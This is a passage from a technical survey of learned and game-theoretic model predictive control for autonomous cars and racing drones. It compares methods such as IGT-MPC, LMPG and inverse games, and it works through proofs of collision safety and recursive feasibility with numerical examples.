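Real cars seldom receive each other's plans, so the oracle is a strong assumption. Kim argues that IGT-MPC does not depend on the quality of its forecasts, because the network encodes the passing order and the forecast only has to keep the collision constraint meaningful for one second. Kim supports this by repeating the scenario 6 run from the same starting state with a simple forecast instead of the oracle. Car 2 again went first and car 1 yielded, at nearly the same times as before.

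This is one run from one starting state, and Kim's two descriptions of the forecast differ. It assumed constant acceleration according to the text, but constant velocity according to the figure caption, which applies the assumption only to the other car's state at the end of the plan. If the caption is right, the collision constraint may still have used the exchanged plans, in which case the run provides no evidence about collision avoidance with poor forecasts.

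The forecast also affects the strategy directly, since $\hat y_N$ is an input to the network. For car 2, the learned cost at 4 seconds favoured a final position 17 to 20 metres along the route with the oracle, but about 10 metres with the simple forecast. For car 1, the favoured position moved from between 10 and 13 metres to about 8. These shifts did not change the passing order, but they might if the cars started closer to the boundary between the two orders.

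The low speeds in the experiment make collision avoidance much easier. When a car travelling at 5 metres per second starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared, a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 1 metre after one second. When a car on a faster road brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the error is 4 metres. The constraint keeps the ego car at least $d_{\min}$ from the predicted position, so an error of that size can use up the whole margin. The experiment therefore shows only that a simple forecast preserved the passing order in one slow encounter between two cooperating cars. A proper test would have the other car brake or pull out unexpectedly in many runs and record the smallest distance between the cars.

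### More than two cars

Kim also tried the method with four cars at the intersection, although it was trained only on pairs of cars. The cars crossed without a collision and in the same order as in a solution of the full four-car game, though slightly later. Four planners with the naive cost and the same one-second horizon deadlocked. Kim reports results from only one starting state and says that broader conclusions need a more rigorous study.

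The approach treats a busy intersection as a collection of two-car encounters, and Kim notes that this can miss situations in which three or more cars depend on one another. For example, suppose four cars arrive together from four directions, all going straight, and in the training data for two crossing cars, the car on the right always goes first. This rule works for each pair, but each of the four cars has another on its right, so all of them wait. Training on four-car games would remove the contradiction, but solving those games takes much longer, and the network would need many more samples to cover twice as many cars.

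## Learning the equilibrium strategy or the other agents' replies

IGT-MPC keeps one number from each solved game and lets the online planner choose the trajectory. A network can do more of the planning by predicting the equilibrium strategy itself. Alternatively, it can predict how other drivers would respond to each plan the ego agent considers, or estimate what those drivers want and pass the estimate to a game solver. The choice affects how fast the controller runs and what goes wrong when the network's output is wrong.

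### A game between networks

Amortised game solving moves the work of finding equilibria into training. The obvious method is to train a network to copy the trajectories from solved games. Averaging over several equilibria does more harm when the network predicts a trajectory than when it predicts a single number. If the solver passes an opponent on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average path goes straight through the opponent.

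Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games*, avoid this problem by never solving the individual games. They give each player a network and train the networks against each other. Write $\pi_{W^i}(z_0)$ for the strategy that player $i$'s network, with weights $W^i$, produces from the joint starting state $z_0$. Training looks for weights such that, for every player $i$,

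$$W^{i,*}\in\arg\min_{W^i}\;\mathbb E_{z_0\sim\mathcal D}\Big[J^i\big(\pi_{W^i}(z_0),\,\pi_{W^{-i,*}}(z_0)\big)\Big].$$

This is a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses network weights and has a cost averaged over a set $\mathcal D$ of starting states. The method needs the players' cost functions but no solved games.

Peters and colleagues find the weights by simultaneous gradient play, in which both networks repeatedly take a small step at the same time, each lowering its own player's cost. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) uses the same method to solve games during operation. It notes that gradient play does not always converge to a Nash equilibrium, though it converged reliably enough in practice.

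Simultaneous gradient descent can fail to find an equilibrium even when each player chooses only one number. Suppose player 1 chooses $a$ to minimise $ab$, and player 2 chooses $b$ to minimise $-ab$. The only equilibrium is $a=b=0$. With step size $\alpha$, each simultaneous step multiplies $a^2+b^2$ by $1+\alpha^2$, so the players spiral outwards from any other starting point. At $\alpha=0.1$, a thousand steps take them about 145 times further from the equilibrium. An engineer can test a trained pair of networks by freezing one and continuing to train the other. If the cost of the player still being trained drops substantially, the pair was not at an equilibrium.

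Some games have no equilibrium in which each player commits to a single trajectory. Peters and colleagues give the example of a pursuer and an evader who each choose a position between −1 and 1. The pursuer wants to be close to the evader, who wants to be far away. The pursuer would move to wherever the evader stands, and the evader would then want to leave. To handle such games, they let each network output several candidate trajectories with a probability for each. In a two-dimensional game of tag, their trained networks produced such a mixed strategy within 2 milliseconds.

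Training does not remove the problem of choosing among several equilibria. Two networks trained together will usually learn the same equilibrium, but a network trained by another company may have learned a different one.

### The Learned Model Predictive Game

*Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters et al., 2026) applies this idea to drone racing with a method called the Learned Model Predictive Game (LMPG). Two drones race for up to five laps, and the one that leads for longer wins. The trailing drone is the attacker and the leading drone is the defender. The attacker may fly 1 metre per second faster, but it must stay at least 0.35 metres from the defender. A referee program tracks their positions and sends each drone its current role.

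Each drone's cost function rewards following the track, flying smoothly and making faster progress than the opponent. It also penalises exceeding the speed limit and, for the attacker only, coming too close to the defender.

The network receives the opponent's position and velocity, the drone's own motion, three points on the track ahead and the drone's role. It proposes a sequence of inputs $\hat u_0,\dots,\hat u_{N-1}$, which may exceed what the drone can do. A final optimisation layer therefore solves

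$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\|u_k-\hat u_k\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x(t),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(u_k)\ge 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h$ encodes the input limits. These constraints restrict only the inputs, so the layer moves each proposed input to the nearest allowed one and computes the resulting flight path. During training, Papuc and colleagues differentiate through the layer's optimality conditions, so the networks learn with the correction in place.

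The training data come from simulated races between the current networks, so they include the states that the networks' own behaviour leads to. In each simulated step, each drone has a 50% chance of not receiving its new plan and continuing with the next input of its old one. This prepares the networks for real flight, where plans arrive late and at irregular times. Papuc and colleagues also add noise to the inputs and loosen the input limits slightly to encourage exploration. Training takes about three hours and 600,000 gradient steps.

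### Races with the clock paused and running

Papuc and colleagues compared LMPG with three other planners. The Model Predictive Game (MPG) solves the game online at every planning step. The other two are predict-then-plan controllers. One assumes that the opponent keeps a constant velocity, and the other forecasts the path the opponent would choose if it were flying alone. Each simulated comparison had 120 races. The drones raced twice from each of 20 pairs of starting positions on each of three tracks, swapping roles for the second race.

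The first tests paused the simulation clock while the planners computed. MPG beat the constant-velocity controller in every race, at both a low speed setting (up to 2 metres per second for the attacker) and a high one (up to 3). The constant-velocity controller never overtook. MPG could anticipate how its opponent would respond to a manoeuvre, while the constant-velocity controller planned as if its opponent would fly straight on regardless.

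With the clock running, MPG still dominated at low speed but lost its advantage at high speed. Planning took about 60 milliseconds on average, during which a drone flying at 3 metres per second covers 18 centimetres, about half the required separation. In complex encounters, planning sometimes took more than 2 seconds, long enough for the drone to travel 6 metres, run out of valid inputs and drift off the track. A separate test by Papuc and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the clock paused but added a fixed delay to MPG's inputs, and its win rate fell as the delay grew.

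MPG's plans were safer than these losses suggest. None of its losses resulted from a collision it caused, whereas the constant-velocity controller caused many collisions. MPG would have been a stronger competitor with a simple fallback plan for when the solver was slow.

LMPG plans in 3.5 milliseconds, during which a drone at top speed moves about a centimetre. It beat all three other planners at high speed when the clock kept running during planning. It also beat MPG when the clock was paused, so that faster planning gave it no advantage. Papuc and colleagues suggest that training found better local solutions than the online solver did. Win rates therefore don't measure how closely LMPG approximates MPG's solution, since an exact copy would only have matched MPG's performance in the paused test.

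A version of LMPG trained on four tracks still beat the stronger predict-then-plan controller on new tracks, though by a slightly smaller margin than the track-specific networks did. It can transfer partly because its network receives the positions of nearby track points relative to the drone. IGT-MPC's networks do not transfer to new road layouts in this way.

The real flights took place in an 8 by 5 metre indoor arena, with 8 races per comparison. They showed the same trends as the simulations, but 8 races are too few to estimate a win rate precisely. The conditions were also favourable, because a motion-capture system tracked both drones and the planners ran on a laptop that sent its plans over Wi-Fi.

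### Collision avoidance as a penalty

LMPG has no hard constraint against collisions. Training minimises an average cost, so it can favour behaviour that occasionally causes a collision if that behaviour gains enough progress in other races. The optimisation layer ensures that the drone can fly the path the network proposes, but it does not include the opponent, so the path may still go through the other drone.

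Peters and colleagues argue that a network which generalises badly makes their plans suboptimal but never infeasible. They point out that this requires each player's constraints to involve only its own motion. If the players shared a collision constraint, the feasibility of one player's plan would depend on the other player's real trajectory, which the network can only predict.

The racing rules also make the problem easier. The attacker is responsible for avoiding collisions, so the defender's cost function has no collision term, and the defender can cut across the attacker's path without penalty. In a race, the attacker then loses, but on a road, swerving in front of another car can cause a serious crash regardless of who is legally responsible. Cars at an intersection also aren't told which role each one has.

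An engineer can restore a hard constraint by using the networks only to provide a forecast and an initial guess for an ordinary MPC problem. The planner would then reject any plan that collides with the other agents' predicted motion, although the prediction could still be wrong. Using the learned strategy directly makes most sense when milliseconds matter, the designer knows the agents' cost functions well, and mistakes do little harm, as in small-scale racing.

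### Keeping a solver online

The network can also provide only the initial guess for an online game solver. *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives* (Liu, 2023) includes such a design. The solver still checks whether its answer satisfies the equilibrium conditions, so a bad guess usually slows the solver down. It can also lead the solver to a different local equilibrium, such as one where the agents pass in the other order.

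For games with finite lists of actions, *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) learns the starting point and also when to switch between solution methods during the computation. Switching improved results by 11.7–14.6% over choosing one method per game. Motion planning would add continuous trajectories and collision constraints, and a good average would not rule out occasional slow solves like those that made MPG lose its races.

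Faster hardware may make learning unnecessary for some problems. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plans car races online by sampling many control sequences in parallel on a graphics processor. Each car in turn chooses its best sampled trajectory while the others' trajectories stay fixed, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. The planner takes 0.095 seconds on average, and Li and colleagues demonstrated it with up to 10 cars. It won 95.24% of their highly interactive races.

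Unlike LMPG, this planner explicitly checks every candidate and selects only from those that stay on the track and keep a minimum distance from the predicted opponents. It is a good option when about a tenth of a second is available for each plan. However, the check is only as reliable as the predicted trajectories, and the average planning time leaves little spare time in a controller that replans ten times a second.

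### Predicting replies to the ego agent's plan

LMPG and IGT-MPC both require cost functions for the other agents. Vazquez, Liniger and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Interactive Motion Prediction and Planning*, avoid this by learning from recorded traffic how drivers behave. They place the learned driver model, or policy, inside the MPC problem. Write $y^j_k$ for the predicted state of vehicle $j$, $y^{-j}_k$ for the states of the remaining vehicles and $m$ for the map. In simplified form, the planner solves

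$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k,y_k)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\\
& y^j_{k+1}=f\big(y^j_k,\;\pi(y^j_k,\,x_k,\,y^{-j}_k,\,m)\big)\quad\text{for every other vehicle } j.
\end{aligned}
$$

The forecast now depends on the plan. If the ego car starts to move into the next lane, the policy $\pi$ receives its new position and may predict that the car behind will slow down.

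The recordings contain the vehicles' positions but not their drivers' inputs, so during training Vazquez and colleagues let the policy drive every vehicle in a simulation for 3 seconds and penalise differences from the recorded motion. At every step the policy receives the other vehicles' simulated positions, so it has to learn to react to them.

A simpler approach is to give an ordinary predictor the ego car's future path as an extra input. Vazquez and colleagues tested this on recordings released by Waymo. Adding the ego car's true future path raised the predictor's average error for the other vehicles' positions after 3 seconds from 2.80 to 3.06 metres, compared with 2.03 metres for the reactive policy. A planner using the simpler predictor could not complete a lane change.

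Vazquez and colleagues solve the planning problem in two ways. In the leader-follower version, the planner samples many ego plans, simulates the other vehicles' replies to each, keeps the best plans and samples again near them. In the best-response version, it optimises the ego plan while holding the other vehicles' trajectories fixed, simulates their replies to the new plan, and repeats. Both versions produced almost the same lane change in a scene with seven vehicles, but the leader-follower version converged faster.

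The leader-follower version requires a lot of computation. For example, with 200 candidate plans, five rounds of sampling and 50 time steps, the planner has to advance the whole traffic scene 50,000 times for one decision. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that planners that refine a plan iteratively are typically limited to simple analytical models of other drivers' reactions because of the computation involved. It proposes an MPC planner that can work with any learned predictor.

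### Counting on others to yield

A planner that predicts other agents' replies can exploit them. Vazquez and colleagues showed this by rewarding the ego car for slowing down another car. The ego car planned to move in front of the other car and brake, because the policy predicted that the other driver would brake in time.

An ordinary planner has no such reward, but it can still show a milder version of the same behaviour. If the policy predicts that drivers always make room, the planner is more likely to cut in, and a distracted driver may not brake. The optimiser also searches for the plan that gets the most favourable predicted reply, which can take the policy far outside its training data. Vazquez and colleagues acknowledge that the leader-follower version may overestimate the ego car's influence, and that it is unclear whether human drivers behave like followers.

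Recorded traffic can make this error worse. People often merge after the driver behind has already left a gap. A network trained on these recordings could learn that drivers usually leave room for merging cars, and the planner would then treat the merge as the cause of the gap.

The lane-change test could not detect such errors, because the same policy that predicted the other vehicles also controlled them. A stronger test would use drivers who react late or refuse to yield. A cautious designer could use the predicted replies in the cost function and a more pessimistic forecast in the collision constraint.

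Reactive policies are most useful in dense traffic, where a car may never merge unless another driver makes room for it. They also suit settings where recordings are plentiful but nobody can specify the drivers' cost functions.

### Inferring what the other agents want

An inverse game starts with observed behaviour and looks for the objectives that would explain it. Suppose the ego agent knows the general form of another driver's cost but not some parameter $\theta$, such as the driver's destination. Let $T(\theta)$ be the equilibrium trajectories for a given $\theta$, and let $H$ select the parts that the ego agent can observe. With equal Gaussian noise on all the measurements, the best single estimate from observations $y^{\text{obs}}$ is

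$$\hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\big\|y^{\text{obs}}-H(T(\theta))\big\|^2 .$$

Liu differentiates through the game solver to find how the predicted motion changes with $\theta$, and updates the estimate of $\theta$ as new observations arrive. The same solver then plans the ego agent's motion. Liu tested the method in simulated ramp merging with up to seven vehicles, and on a ground robot that followed a person.

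A single estimate is risky when several objectives explain the same behaviour. A car approaching an intersection may be about to turn left or go straight, and until it starts to turn, its motion fits both. The error is then nearly the same for each possible destination, so the solver can return an almost arbitrary one.

In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to produce a range of plausible destinations. One part of the network compresses the last 15 observations into a probability distribution over a hidden code, and another part turns samples of this code into destinations. During training, a game solver computes the motion that each destination implies, and the network learns to produce destinations whose computed motion matches the observed motion. The method therefore needs no labels for the drivers'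 true destinations.

After training, the network draws 1,000 possible destinations in about 7 milliseconds without running the game solver. The planner then groups them into two clusters and still has to solve a game online to minimise the ego car's expected cost across both.

Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection. In the most dangerous group, the other car turned left and arrived first. Planning with the full range of destinations led to no collisions in this group, while planning with a randomly initialised single estimate led to collisions in 17.05% of encounters. The reported percentages imply 22 collisions in 129 encounters for the single estimate. This was hardly better than planning with a destination drawn from the learned prior, without using the current observations, which led to collisions in 17.83% of encounters.

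Jain and colleagues used an unusual definition of "collision", counting one whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in the same group of encounters when the planner knew the true destination. The cost function also encourages collision avoidance only through a penalty, so these results do not show that the planner satisfies a hard safety constraint.

The simulated opponents also suited the method, because they played the game the planner assumed and their destinations came from the same distribution as the training data. A real driver may have a goal unlike any in the training data. Liu found that an early version of the method, tested on a simpler problem, could give "wrong but certain predictions" for unfamiliar data.

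Camera images can help before a car's motion shows where it is going. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues made every left-turning car blue and every other car red, as a stand-in for turn signals. Adding images reduced the collision rate in the dangerous group from 1.57% to zero. A network trained on real data could rely just as much on an accidental association between appearance and behavior.

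The unknown cost can also be a neural network. In *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, Sun and Murphey (2025) first learn how each agent moves when it ignores the others, then learn a shared cost for how agents affect one another. In a simulated task where five agents had to avoid one another, the policy learned from 50 demonstrations performed about as well as the game solver that generated them. Demonstrations from people would be a harder test, since people may not play an equilibrium.

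### When agents misjudge each other

Most inverse games assume that the agents know one another's objectives and only the observer has to infer them. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) shows how this assumption can mislead an observer. For example, a car wants to move into a lane that another car occupies. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other may conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

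Khan and colleagues instead estimate each driver's objective and what that driver believes about the other's objective. They model each driver as solving a separate game based on these beliefs and carrying out only their own part of the solution. In 64 simulated lane changes, drivers with slightly wrong beliefs could still complete the manoeuvre, sometimes aggressively, but larger errors often led to deadlock.

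The extra detail makes inference harder, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same motion. In one run, the method initially inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the centre of the road, which explained the deadlock but was wrong. The estimates improved when one car began to change lanes. After the cars separated, the drivers' beliefs no longer affected their motion, so further observations couldn't correct the remaining error.

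Inverse games work best when a few unknowns, such as destinations and preferred speeds, explain most of the differences between agents. They adapt to individual drivers, which a fixed terminal cost cannot do, but the planner usually still has to solve a game online.

### Learning a game with a unique equilibrium

Besides linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* requires the learned game to be strongly monotone. To define this, let $z$ contain all the agents' decisions, and let $F(z)$ contain the gradient of each agent's cost with respect to its own decisions. The game is strongly monotone if, for some $\mu>0$ and all $z$ and $z'$,

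$$\big(F(z)-F(z')\big)^\top(z-z')\;\ge\;\mu\,\|z-z'\|^2 .$$

For a single agent, this means the cost is strongly convex. If the shared constraints define a non-empty, closed and convex set, the game has exactly one variational equilibrium, the kind in which all agents have the same multiplier on each shared constraint. The earlier example of two cars sharing a metre of road width satisfies the condition with $\mu=2$, and the equal split is its only variational equilibrium.

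The method treats each recorded action as the first move of an equilibrium and adjusts the costs until the computed first moves match the recordings. It needs no record of what the agents planned to do next. In a numerical example, three agents controlled a randomly generated process, and the training data came from seven recordings of 200 steps. The learned controller took 21 to 96 microseconds per step. Its error in reproducing the process outputs ranged from 0.3% to 7%, depending on how many future moves the learned game included. The error was lowest when the learned game included the same number of future moves as the agents' own game.

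The controller is of limited use for avoiding collisions because it strictly enforces only the limits on inputs. It can exceed limits on outputs for a penalty, and these would include limits on the distance between two cars. Training also encourages stability only for the controller without active constraints, so it does not guarantee stability when a constraint is active.

The requirement for a convex set of feasible plans is a more basic obstacle. At an intersection, "car 1 first" and "car 2 first" are both feasible, but averaging the two plans can make the cars arrive together. A convex set that contains both plans must also contain their average. The method therefore suits problems where the order is already fixed, such as cars following one another in a lane, where a minimum gap is a linear constraint. At an intersection, another part of the controller would have to choose the order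 first.

### Comparing the options

The times below come from different problems and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| What the network or learned model predicts | Where it enters the controller | Online cost | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the encounter will turn out (IGT-MPC) | Terminal cost of an MPC problem | One MPC solve, about 0.06–0.10 s on average at the intersection | The car heads for a poor end state; the collision constraint still applies to the forecast |
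| The equilibrium strategy (LMPG) | Replaces the online game solver | 3.5 ms | The drone can follow a bad or colliding plan that respects its input limits |
| An initial guess for the equilibrium | Starting point of an online game solver | A game solve, often shorter but with no fixed upper limit | The solver takes longer, fails or finds a different local equilibrium |
| Other drivers' replies | Prediction model inside MPC | Many policy evaluations for each decision | The car may cut in and rely on a driver who does not yield |
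| Other drivers' objectives | Cost functions of an online game | About 7 ms for 1,000 samples, plus a game solve | The planner solves the wrong game, possibly with high confidence |
| The costs of a monotone linear-quadratic game | The game that the controller solves at each step | 21–96 µs | The controller imitates the agents poorly and may exceed output limits |

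## What constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility require

An MPC planner checks each plan for collisions before the car follows it, but the check covers only the plan's horizon and relies on the forecast made at that moment. A safety proof must also cover every later plan, including those made after another car does something unexpected.

### A feasible plan that ends in a collision

The earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle assumed a plan at constant speed, but a plan with full braking can have the same flaw. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and is 9 metres from a blocked point. The controller plans one second at a time. Under full braking, the plan covers $10\cdot 1-\tfrac12\cdot 5\cdot 1^2=7.5$ metres and ends with the car still moving at 5 metres per second. The plan satisfies every constraint because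 it ends before the blocked point and respects the braking limit. But the car needs $10^2/(2\cdot 5)=10$ metres to stop and has only 9.

Replanning does not prevent the collision. Suppose the controller replans every 0.1 seconds and brakes as hard as it can from the start. After 0.3 seconds, it can still find a feasible plan, which ends 8.8 metres from the starting point. After 0.4 seconds, the planning problem has no solution, because the car would reach 9.1 metres even with another second of full braking. The car hits the obstacle about 1.4 seconds after the start, at 3.2 metres per second. The first four planning problems had solutions even though the collision was unavoidable from the start.

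If the controller had required every plan to end at a standstill, no plan would have been feasible from the starting point. A controller that had applied this requirement from further back would not have reached that point at 10 metres per second.

### The proof by shifting the old plan

The standard proof of recursive feasibility constructs a plan for the next time step from the current one. The plan made at time $k$ assigns state $x_{n|k}$ and input $u_{n|k}$ to time $n$. The collision constraint for time $n$, based on the information available at time $k$, is $g_{n|k}(x,u)\le 0$. For the distance constraint used earlier, $g_{n|k}=d_{\min}-\operatorname{dist}(x,\hat y_{n|k})$. A known control law $\kappa$ keeps the car inside the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$.

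Suppose the problem at time $k$ has a solution, and the car applies the first input $u_{k|k}$. For time $k+1$, drop that input, keep the others and append one safe input:

$$u_{k+1|k},\;u_{k+2|k},\;\dots,\;u_{k+N-1|k},\;\kappa(x_{k+N|k}).$$

This plan has to pass four checks.

1. **Starting state.** The plan has to start where the car now is. The car has moved to $f(x_k,u_{k|k})$, which the old plan called $x_{k+1|k}$. This step uses an exact model of the ego car, and it also assumes exact measurements and an input that arrives on time.
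2. **Limits on states and inputs.** Up to time $k+N-1$, the plan repeats states and inputs that already satisfied $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$, and these limits have not changed.
3. **Collisions during the repeated steps.** The old plan satisfied $g_{n|k}\le 0$, but the new problem imposes $g_{n|k+1}\le 0$. This step uses forecasts that never become more restrictive along the old plan.
4. **The added step.** The old plan ended in $\mathcal X_f$. From there, $\kappa$ provides an allowed input that causes no collision and leaves the car in $\mathcal X_f$. This step uses the terminal set.

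The problem at time $k+1$ therefore has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. The car also satisfies the constraints at each step, because each new problem applies them to the car's current position and the measured positions of the others.

This argument does not depend on the cost function. The car can follow any feasible plan, even a poor one, so a badly trained terminal cost cannot invalidate the proof. The proof still requires the terminal set, however well the terminal cost is trained.

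The proof shows that a solution exists, but the solver may not find it within 0.1 seconds. A careful implementation therefore stores the shifted plan as a fallback, which the next section describes.

When there are limits on how fast the inputs can change, the appended input must also be reachable from the one before it. For example, a car that brakes at its limit until it stops may not be able to release the brake in a single step. The plan then has to reduce the braking earlier, and the terminal set has to restrict the last input as well as the last state.

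The four checks also apply only at the sampled instants, and a car at 10 metres per second moves a metre in the 0.1 seconds between samples. *CIAO* (Schoels, Rutquist and colleagues, 2020) covers the time between samples for robots with linear dynamics. It treats a place as occupied if an obstacle is there at any moment during the step, and enlarges the safety margin by the furthest the robot can move in one step. For a car limited to 10 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared, that adds $10\cdot0.1+\tfrac12\cdot5\cdot0.1^2\approx1.03$ metres.

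### Forecasts that never become more restrictive

Textbook MPC proofs usually pass the third check without effort, since the designer knows all the constraints in advance. Pedestrians and other drivers create constraints that the controller discovers as it goes. Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, extend the proof to such constraints by assuming that, for every later time $n$,

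$$g_{n|k+1}(x_{n|k},u_{n|k})\;\le\;g_{n|k}(x_{n|k},u_{n|k}).$$

New information may loosen the constraints on the old plan, but it must not make the plan violate them. If the plan avoided every place a pedestrian could be in two seconds, the next update must not add a place that the plan passes through at that time. The update can add places elsewhere, because the proof reuses only the old plan.

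With a single predicted trajectory, this condition fails as soon as the other driver deviates slightly from it. Suppose car 2 is travelling at 5 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. A constant-velocity forecast places it 5 metres further along in one second. Car 2 then brakes for 0.1 seconds, covering 0.49 metres and slowing to 4.8 metres per second. The new forecast for the same instant is $0.49+0.9\cdot4.8=4.81$ metres. If the ego car planned to follow directly behind with exactly $d_{\min}$ of clearance, its old plan is now 19 centimetres too close. Plans with no spare clearance are common because the optimiser reduces clearance wherever that lowers the cost.

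The prediction can instead be the set of positions that car 2 can reach, rather than a single trajectory. One second ahead, car 2 can be anywhere from 4 to 6 metres further along. After it has braked for 0.1 seconds, the range for that same instant is 4.00 to 5.62 metres. The new range lies inside the old one, so a plan that avoided the old range also avoids the new one.

This works in general because anything car 2 can do from its new position was already part of something it could do from its old one. Let $\mathcal W_{n|k}$ be the set of states that the other agent might occupy at time $n$, as computed at time $k$. Batkovic and colleagues build it step by step from a motion model $\omega$ and a bounded set $\Xi$ of possible actions, and they define the constraint by the worst case:

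$$\mathcal W_{n+1|k}\supseteq\{\omega(w,\xi):w\in\mathcal W_{n|k},\ \xi\in\Xi\},\qquad
g_{n|k}(x,u)=\max_{w\in\mathcal W_{n|k}}\gamma(x,u,w).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the collision constraint for one state $w$ of the other agent. When $\mathcal W_{n|k+1}$ lies inside $\mathcal W_{n|k}$, the maximum cannot increase because it is taken over no new states. The full model also lets the other agent's motion depend on the ego car's, so it can represent a pedestrian who changes course because a car is not yielding.

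Even with a better predictor, a single predicted trajectory can fail the condition for recursive feasibility. When the predictor's most likely guess changes from "goes straight" to "turns left", the other agent's forecast position at a given instant can jump by several metres in one update. A single trajectory does meet the condition if the other agent announces its exact path and then keeps to it.

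Recursive feasibility also requires more than forecasts that always contain the region that is really occupied. Schoels and colleagues assume such forecasts, which is enough for their proof because the prediction stays fixed. If a predictor runs again at every step, each new forecast could contain the real region and still block part of the old plan.

Small implementation choices can cause the same problem. If each position measurement can be off by 20 centimetres, a set built around the newest measurement may extend outside the previous set. A box aligned with the other car's heading may do the same once that car has turned. The engineer can fix both cases by intersecting each new set with the old set for the same instant, since the true position lies in both sets. If the other car leaves the old set, the intersection excludes its true position or is empty. The controller has to detect this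 as a broken assumption, because the planner would otherwise treat the space outside the intersection as free.

Reachable sets grow quickly with the horizon. Within three seconds, car 2 could stop after 6.25 metres or, without a speed limit, travel 24 metres. A later section discusses the separate decision of how much behaviour the set should allow.

### Where the plan has to end

If the sets keep growing, they eventually cover the whole road, and no moving car can avoid them forever. Batkovic and colleagues therefore assume that the car has a safe set of states, in which it satisfies every constraint whatever the others do and can stay within the set. Their examples include a parked car, a stopped robot arm and a ship in port.

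For a parked car, this assumption is partly a convention. A pedestrian could walk into the car, and a reachable set computed from walking speed alone would include the car's position. Batkovic and colleagues rule this out by assuming in their model that nobody moves into a car in the safe set. They justify this partly on the grounds that a properly parked car is not to blame if someone hits it. The resulting guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that no collision will happen.

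The plan can reach the safe set after the part of the horizon that the cost function scores. Batkovic and colleagues extend the plan from $N$ to $M$ steps and require it to satisfy all the constraints throughout and end in the safe set. The terminal set at step $N$ is then the set of states from which the car can still reach the safe set in the remaining $M-N$ steps. This avoids computing the terminal set in advance but makes the optimisation problem larger.

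Requiring a standstill also limits the car's speed. A car that brakes at $b$ and has to stop within $T$ seconds can travel no faster than $bT$, which in the braking example is 5 metres per second. In a simulation by Batkovic and colleagues, a vehicle that could brake at only 1 metre per second squared had a target speed of 4 metres per second, and an obstacle blocked the route at 20 metres for the first 15 seconds. All the controllers planned 2 seconds ahead. The two without a safe set ran past the obstacle's position. The one with a safe set stopped in time and continued once the obstacle had gone, but it never reached its target speed. By the formula, it could not exceed 2 metres per second and would have needed a 4-second horizon to drive at 4.

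With a long enough horizon, requiring each plan to end in a full stop can add little travel time. Schoels and colleagues imposed this requirement while planning 50 steps ahead in 50 simulated scenes, each with five randomly placed round obstacles. With circular free regions, their robot's median travel time was 3.7% above a time-optimal reference, and the worst case was 15% above it. Part of the extra time came from how the method approximates free space.

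Where the car stops matters as much as whether it stops, because recursive feasibility does not guarantee progress. If the safe set includes every stationary state, two cars that have blocked each other in the middle of an intersection can stay there forever and still satisfy the theorem.

The designer can exclude the crossing from the safe set, so that a car may enter only if its plan also takes it out the other side. This requires a much longer plan than the ten steps used in IGT-MPC. Suppose the crossing is 10 metres wide, and a car 4 metres long enters at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The car must travel 14 metres to clear the crossing and end at a standstill, which takes about 4 seconds, or 41 steps of 0.1 seconds.

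Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) suggests a safe set in which the car keeps a certain distance behind the vehicle ahead and matches its speed. The paper leaves open how to treat a car that stops in a crossroads or at a zebra crossing to give way.

### Tests with simulated pedestrians

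The 2023 work applies the theory to city driving and includes two simulations, one where the forecast condition holds and one where it does not. A car drives along a straight road towards a pedestrian who is hidden by a wall and about to cross. The controller plans 5 seconds ahead, in 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and must end each plan with the car stopped.

In the first simulation, the controller considered only pedestrians that its sensors had detected. A pedestrian came into view after about 1.5 seconds, which suddenly shortened the stretch of road available to the car. The car braked fully but hit the pedestrian. Its safe set did not prevent the collision because the forecast condition had failed.

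In the second, the controller assumed that someone might step out from behind the wall and planned for this "virtual" pedestrian as well. The car slowed down, gave way to the real pedestrian and then drove on. When nobody appeared, it still slowed down but did not have to stop, because it could see more as it got closer. The condition therefore covers people whom the car cannot yet see, so a system that predicts only detected objects does not meet it.

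The controller that collided never reported an infeasible problem because its designers had replaced the hard collision constraint with a heavy penalty, so the solver could always return a plan. Anyone judging a reported feasibility rate should check for such penalties, since they allow a planner to hit someone even when every problem it solves is feasible.

Batkovic and colleagues road-tested the controller in a Volvo XC90 on a closed track. The car turned left at a four-way intersection and had to pass two pedestrian crossings. The pedestrians were simulated, partly because the car had no working vision system. At the first crossing, the car stopped for a pedestrian. At the second, it slowed down, determined that it could clear the crossing before the next pedestrian arrived, and accelerated through.

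At each step, the controller solved up to three versions of the planning problem in parallel, one for each combination of pedestrians to yield to. To yield, the car must stay before the near edge of the stretch that a pedestrian may occupy, and to go first it must be past the far edge. The printed formula has these two edges swapped. The shifted plan keeps the old combination, so an implementation must always solve the version for that combination.

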